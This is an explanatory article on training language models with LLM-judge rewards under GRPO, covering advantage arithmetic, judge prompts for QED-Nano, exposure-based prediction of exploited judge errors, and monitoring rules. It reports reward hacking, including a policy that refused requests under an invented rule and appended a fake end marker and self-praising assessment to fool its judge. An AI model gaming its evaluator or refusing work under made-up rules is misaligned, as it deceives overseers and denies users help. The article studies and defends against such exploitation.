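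Experts don't have to grade all 540. On final-answer problems, a solution with the wrong answer must be wrong, so a program can collect hundreds of wrong solutions. The tester then has the judge score them without giving it the known answer. For proof problems, experts could start with the proofs that the judge accepts, since each wrong one is a mistake by the judge. They need to check how many of the rejected proofs were correct only if the judge accepted very few wrong ones.

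## Training a model on the judge's scores

The judge's false-positive rate F is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, so it depends on which wrong solutions the judge sees. A test set contains a fixed mixture of them, but training changes the mixture. Suppose a judge rejects every wrong solution except those that dismiss the hardest step as "a routine calculation", which it always accepts. If 1 in 100 of the policy's wrong solutions does this, F is 1%, which would look excellent in a test. But training makes these solutions more common, because they are the only wrong ones that earn a reward. If they grow to half of the wrong solutions, F rises to 50%, even though the judge and the prompt haven't changed.

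### How much one verdict counts

In GRPO, the effect of a verdict depends on the other verdicts in the group. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and the judge accepts a share q of them, for a reward of 1 each. The average reward is q. An accepted solution is 1 − q above the average, and a rejected one is q below it. The squared distances add up to 8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q). Dividing by 7 (one less than the group size, a standard correction for small samples) and taking the square root gives the standard deviation, √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantages are therefore

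accepted: (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

rejected: −q / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = −√(7q/(8(1 − q)))

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted solution | Advantage of each rejected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

(Dividing by 8 instead of 7, as in the earlier example with four proofs, makes every advantage about 7% larger.)

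When the judge gives all eight solutions in a group the same verdict, the group provides no training signal for the policy, so a very strict prompt can waste as much compute as a very lenient one. If the judge accepts 2% of the solutions to a problem, about 85% of groups contain no accepted solution, and the same share contain no rejected solution if it accepts 98%.

A wrong acceptance counts most on a hard problem. If the judge accepts only one of eight attempts and that attempt is wrong, its advantage is 2.47, about 2.6 times what it would be in a group with four acceptances. Any correct solution that the judge rejected gets −0.35. Wrong rejections count most on easy problems, where the only rejected solution in a group of eight gets −2.47. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Ackermann and colleagues did, reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. A lone accepted solution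 then gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 in a group with four acceptances.

Errors that fall at random do less damage than these numbers suggest. If the judge accepts a certain kind of solution with probability f, the average advantage of that kind is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

so it becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average solution to the same problem. Take the judge from the first section, with R = 0.95 and F = 0.10, on a problem where 5% of solutions are correct. It accepts q ≈ 14% of all solutions, and two-thirds of its rewards go to wrong ones. Even so, the average advantage is about +2.3 for correct solutions and −0.1 for wrong ones, so training still moves in the right direction. But if the judge accepts one particular kind of wrong solution 60% of the time, that kind has an average advantage of +1.3 and will spread. On an easy problem where 80%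 of solutions are correct, the same kind has an average advantage of −0.4 and will become rarer.

### Choosing a judge for QED-Nano

Qu and colleagues compared reward prompts before they trained QED-Nano, a small proof-writing model. A judge that scores every solution too high by the same amount does no harm in GRPO, so they subtracted each problem's average score from the judge's scores, did the same with the reference grades, and measured the average distance between the two.

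For example, suppose the human grades for three proofs of the same problem are 0, 1 and 5. A judge that gives them 2, 3 and 7 has an error of zero, even though every score is two points too high. A judge that gives 0, 4 and 5 gets only one proof wrong, but its error is 1.33.

Their first test used 438 human-graded solutions to 22 competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B, at its medium reasoning setting, scored them under five prompts. All five included a marking scheme, so the OPC and GIMO prompts differ from the versions Mahdavi and colleagues tested.

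| Prompt | Main instruction | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OPC | Follow the scheme exactly and punish skipped steps | 1.57 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme, with little further guidance | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | Treat the scheme as advice and credit other valid methods | 1.43 |
| GIMO | Classify every flaw as a critical error or a justification gap | 1.36 |
| ProofBench Strict | Follow the scheme when assigning points | 1.21 |

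The two ProofBench prompts differ in only a few phrases, but those phrases change the grading standard, and the error is 15% lower under the strict prompt. The strict prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme and to penalise a missing step automatically. But it keeps the flexible prompt's instruction to credit a different valid method and still calls the scheme "advisory" in one place, so it is unclear which of these instructions produced the improvement. Strictness about the scheme can't be the whole explanation, because the OPC prompt is also strict about it and came last.

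Ma and colleagues found that flexible instructions led to slightly better rankings of proofs. The conflict may come from the different measures used. The error that Qu and colleagues measured also depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any uniform stretching or shrinking of the scores. The test covers only 22 problems and has no margins of error, so the gap between GIMO and the flexible ProofBench prompt could easily be due to chance. It would also help to know the error of a judge that gives every solution the same score.

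A second test compared judge models and reasoning budgets under the strict prompt. It used solutions to 60 problems from the training set, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference.

| Judge | Scheme only | Scheme and worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

A larger judge or a longer analysis barely reduced the error, and the worked solution slightly increased it. Qu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning and no worked solution, mainly because it is cheap and fast. The judge has to score 1,024 solutions per batch, 16 for each of 64 problems. One weakness of this test is that Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, so a judge could score well by interpreting them as Gemini does, even where a mathematician would disagree.

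### What the training achieved

Before GRPO, the policy learned to imitate proofs written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-Math-V2. The table shows the two stages separately. The scores are percentages, and Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-4B) | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
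| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After GRPO | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

GRPO added almost 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where nearly all of the gain came from imitation. The ten-point rise on final answers is the best evidence that the policy became better at mathematics, because persuasive writing can't make a wrong answer correct. Qu and colleagues report no training runs with the other four prompts, so it is unknown whether training with the prompt that had an error of 1.21 produced a better policy than training with one that had an error of 1.57 would have.

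The judge also influenced which problems the policy trained on. GPT-OSS-20B graded 128 attempts at each problem by the starting model, and Qu and colleagues removed the problems on which no attempt succeeded. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of attempts, a problem the model never solves has a 72% chance of at least one apparent success. The problem could then stay in the training set, where every reward for it would be an error.

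Qu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, which had not supplied the training rewards, and an experienced human evaluator from their team to check for exploitation of the judge. They found no clear evidence of it. The evaluator and Gemini agreed on most problems but disagreed strongly on one, a geometry problem from the 2025 IMO. Gemini considered the solution correct, but the evaluator gave it 0 out of 7. The solution used one letter for two different quantities, contained a wrong formula and skipped a long calculation as "straightforward". QED-Nano had produced it with a procedure that revises many attempts. Qu and colleagues don't regard it as deliberate exploitation, since other models tried similar calculations on the same problem.

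The evaluator's notes cover only 14 problems and are less reassuring than this summary. The evaluator considered the judge's grade or the marking scheme too lenient on several other solutions. For one long geometry proof, the evaluator wrote "I will simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct", so that proof had no independent check. The evaluator was also looking for exploitation of Gemini, while the policy had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. Both the training reward and Gemini's grades rose, which makes large-scale exploitation of GPT-OSS-20B unlikely, but this comparison would not reveal a flaw that both models overlook.

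### Predicting which errors will spread

A policy learns only from solutions that it writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links the success of reinforcement learning to whether the starting model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. The same should be true of unwanted behaviour, because a flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy writes something that triggers it.

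In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) base an audit on this idea. For each kind of error, they multiply how often the starting policy produces it, how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and the number of responses per training step. The product, which they call the exposure, is the expected number of false rewards per step from that error.

In one training run, the policy made one type of error in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 accepted errors per step. The judge accepted a second type of error 90% of the time, but the policy made it in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The first type spread during training, although testing the judge alone would have suggested that the second was the greater risk.

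The judges in this study only had to compare a final answer with a known one. The errors were 14 kinds of answer with no mathematical content, which some judges accept. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues introduced them by fine-tuning it on examples that contained them in controlled proportions. They then trained the policy with GRPO against seven judges. An error counted as spreading once its share of wrongly accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

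Errors spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. In each of these 12, the error with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which error would spread first in 6 of them, and the frequency of each error in the policy's solutions alone did so in 2. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for 10 more runs before training, and 9 were right.

Exposure also roughly predicted when the first error would spread. The number of steps this took was about 280 divided by the error's exposure, so an error with an exposure of 2 took roughly 140 steps. In the main runs, no error with an exposure below 1.92 spread. These numbers probably depend on the learning rate and other training settings, so 1.92 may not be a safe limit in other runs.

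All 12 affected runs used hard problems, as GRPO's advantage formula would suggest. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems, so a falsely rewarded response had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted about two-thirds of responses to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

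Accuracy on a test set can be a poor basis for choosing a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate but was exploited in just one of its three runs. The more accurate judge accepted the empty answers more often, an error that rarely shows up on ordinary answers. However, its prompt included the problem and the other judge's did not. Zhao and colleagues had found that omitting the problem makes judges less likely to accept empty answers, so the prompts may account for part of the difference.

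When Lyu and colleagues had software reject the first error to spread, another spread instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. In six runs, a second error appeared after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Exposure at the start of training doesn't predict these later errors because the policy's behavior has changed by then.

The main limitation is that the researchers planted the errors. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and less than 4% in six of the later runs. Three runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Some newer judges may also have fewer of these flaws. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each planted answer on at most 1.5% of problems, while Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of them on about 85%.

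Nobody has a comparable list of errors for proofs, but a trainer can compile one. The judge scores about 4,000 of the starting policy's solutions. An expert then reads a sample of the accepted ones, mainly on hard problems, and groups the wrong ones by the kind of flaw. The size of each group reflects both factors in the product. If an error has an exposure of 2 in batches of 256, about 30 of the 4,000 solutions would contain it and be accepted. If the judgements are as long as GPT-OSS-120B's on proofs, scoring the solutions costs about as much as the larger of the two wording tests described earlier.

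### Judges that reason before scoring

Jayarao and colleagues found that judges are more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies. They used general instructions, such as requests for essays, and treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

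The policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from nearly all of these judges. The table shows how GPT-OSS-120B's scores changed over the same period. Agreement is 100 when a judge's scores match GPT-OSS-120B's perfectly and about 0 when they match only by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
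| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each instruction | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set doesn't predict the outcome of training on its scores. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table but was one of only two judges whose policies ended with high scores. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving too far from the original policy made no difference. Longer reasoning helped. Judges that learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more exploitation than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote about 980 did best.

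But the high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the policies trained with a reasoning judge and found the same pattern throughout: the policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, marked the end of its response, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave these outputs high scores. The small judges had learned their reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B and may have picked up its weaknesses, which would explain why the same outputs misled both the small judges and the model meant to check them.

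After early runs, Liu and colleagues revised the judge's prompt, adding markers around the policy's output and a rule that any text written to obtain a high score should count as very poor. The policies still found the trick. The researchers then changed the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules aimed at this trick, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it. They tested these later prompts informally, giving no figures and using finished outputs without training a new policy. A stronger warning might work better during training, before the policy has perfected the trick, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on one.

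Switching to a different model as the checker wasn't enough to detect the trick either. GPT-4.1, with a different prompt and a different task (choosing the better of two responses), preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Both checkers come from OpenAI, so a model from another company might have detected it. The result still calls for some caution about Gemini 3 Pro's grades for QED-Nano, and it makes the human check and the final-answer results more important.

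This trick poses little danger when solutions are checked against a known answer, because a refusal would fail the check. A policy could still influence a judge of proofs by writing a fake ending followed by a favourable review, because its text goes directly into the judge's prompt. Ordinary software can reject solutions that contain the template's markers or a verdict line before the judge sees them.

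### A strong language model as the judge

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a team at Meta tested reasoning judges on mathematics using a method they call RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model). The team trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't reliably compare. The table gives the policy's average score on five competitions with final answers. Before training, that average was 35.2%.

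| Source of the reward | Without the known answer | With the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | | 35.7 |
| Best of three models that output only a number | 36.1 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 41.3 | |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, after training on this policy's solutions | 43.4 | 43.2 |

Every Qwen3 judge in the table beat the rule-based checker and the number-only models. Even a judge the same size as the policy helped, though a larger one helped more. The benchmarks check final answers, so these gains can't have come only from the policy writing solutions that a judge scores highly.

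Giving a large judge the known answer made little difference to the policy trained on its scores. Qwen3-32B judged a separate set of solutions about 16% more accurately with the answer, but the policy did slightly worse. One possible reason is that most of the judge's errors without the answer were close to random, which would weaken the updates without pushing the policy towards any particular kind of mistake.

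The trained judge's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Without the known answer, it beat the untrained Qwen3-32B by an average of 1.5 points. Nearly all of this difference comes from one competition, where several scores are whole numbers of problems out of 30, which suggests that each policy tried each problem only once. On the other four competitions, the average difference is about 0.3 points. Training the judge on other models' solutions gave slightly worse results than not training it.

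These comparisons vary the judge model, its training and its access to the answer, but not the wording of the reward prompt. No study in this section includes a controlled test in which two policies train on scores from the same judge with differently worded prompts. The best available evidence on wording is indirect, such as the five errors from QED-Nano.

The team also showed how much a weak judge can harm training. They trained another policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, using three ways of checking its final answers against the known ones. The scores are averages over a broader set of benchmarks, on which this policy scored 13.3% before training.

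| Checker | Trained on problems with mostly simple answers | Trained on problems with complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier, a small model trained to compare answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

General-Verifier agreed with human labels on 83% of a difficult test set, but the policy trained on its scores for complex answers ended up worse than it started. On simple answers, General-Verifier was almost as good as GPT-OSS-120B. The study doesn't establish why training on complex answers failed. The policy may have exploited weaknesses in General-Verifier, which was one of the additional judges Lyu and colleagues selected because they accepted at least one kind of empty answer about 10% of the time. Ordinary errors in comparing complex expressions could also be responsible.

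### What to log and when to stop

The judge's average reward rises both when the policy improves and when the policy exploits the judge, so it can't show whether training is working. The following measurements help distinguish the two cases.

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The judge's reward and an independent score on the same held-out problems | The reward keeps rising while the independent score stalls or falls |
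| The judge's verdicts on final-answer problems, with the known answer hidden from it | It accepts a growing share of wrong answers |
| The share of groups in which all verdicts agree, by difficulty | More than about half of the groups teach nothing |
| The length, opening words and repeated phrases of accepted solutions | One form spreads quickly |
| An expert's reading of accepted solutions to hard problems | The same flaw keeps appearing |
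| Solutions cut off at the token limit and verdicts that the parser can't read | Either share rises |

The independent score should come from a source that can't share the judge's systematic errors. A final-answer checker is ideal, and Lyu and colleagues ran one alongside the judge without using it in the reward. For proofs, a judge from another company is useful but can't replace a human reader. Reading fifty accepted solutions is enough to notice a common flaw, but not to measure precision well. If 80% are correct, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

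A reasonable rule is to pause training when the gap between the reward and the independent score widens in two evaluations in a row, or when one kind of wrong but accepted solution has become five percentage points more common. Lyu and colleagues used the second limit to decide that an error was spreading. Their runs reached it in as few as 40 steps, so evaluating every 10 steps is sensible at first.

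If most groups have identical verdicts, the first thing to check is whether the problems are too easy or too hard for the policy. If the problems are suitable, the standard in the prompt may be wrong. As the policy improves, a stricter standard can separate solutions that would all pass a lenient one. Qu and colleagues suggest tightening the penalties gradually during training, though they haven't tested this.

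If one error is spreading and software can recognise it, a rule in the code is more reliable than a warning in the prompt. Many mathematical errors can only be recognised with judgement, and for these the trainer can add an instruction to the prompt or a zero-credit item to the marking scheme. The revised prompt should reject most of the examples of the error collected during training and still accept the correct solutions in the test set. It also needs a new audit, because the model may switch to a different error once this one stops earning credit.

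It is usually safer to restart from a checkpoint saved before the error began to spread than to continue training with a corrected judge. Continued training can remove the error on problems where the policy also writes solutions that the judge accepts. But on a hard problem, every solution the policy writes may now contain the error. If the corrected judge rejects all eight solutions, training does not discourage the error.

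If the expert finds many unrelated errors instead of one, rewording the prompt probably won't be enough, and the trainer needs a stronger judge or easier problems. The checks should continue even if the first few hundred steps reveal no problems, because in the study by Liu and colleagues, the policies trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores suddenly jumped.
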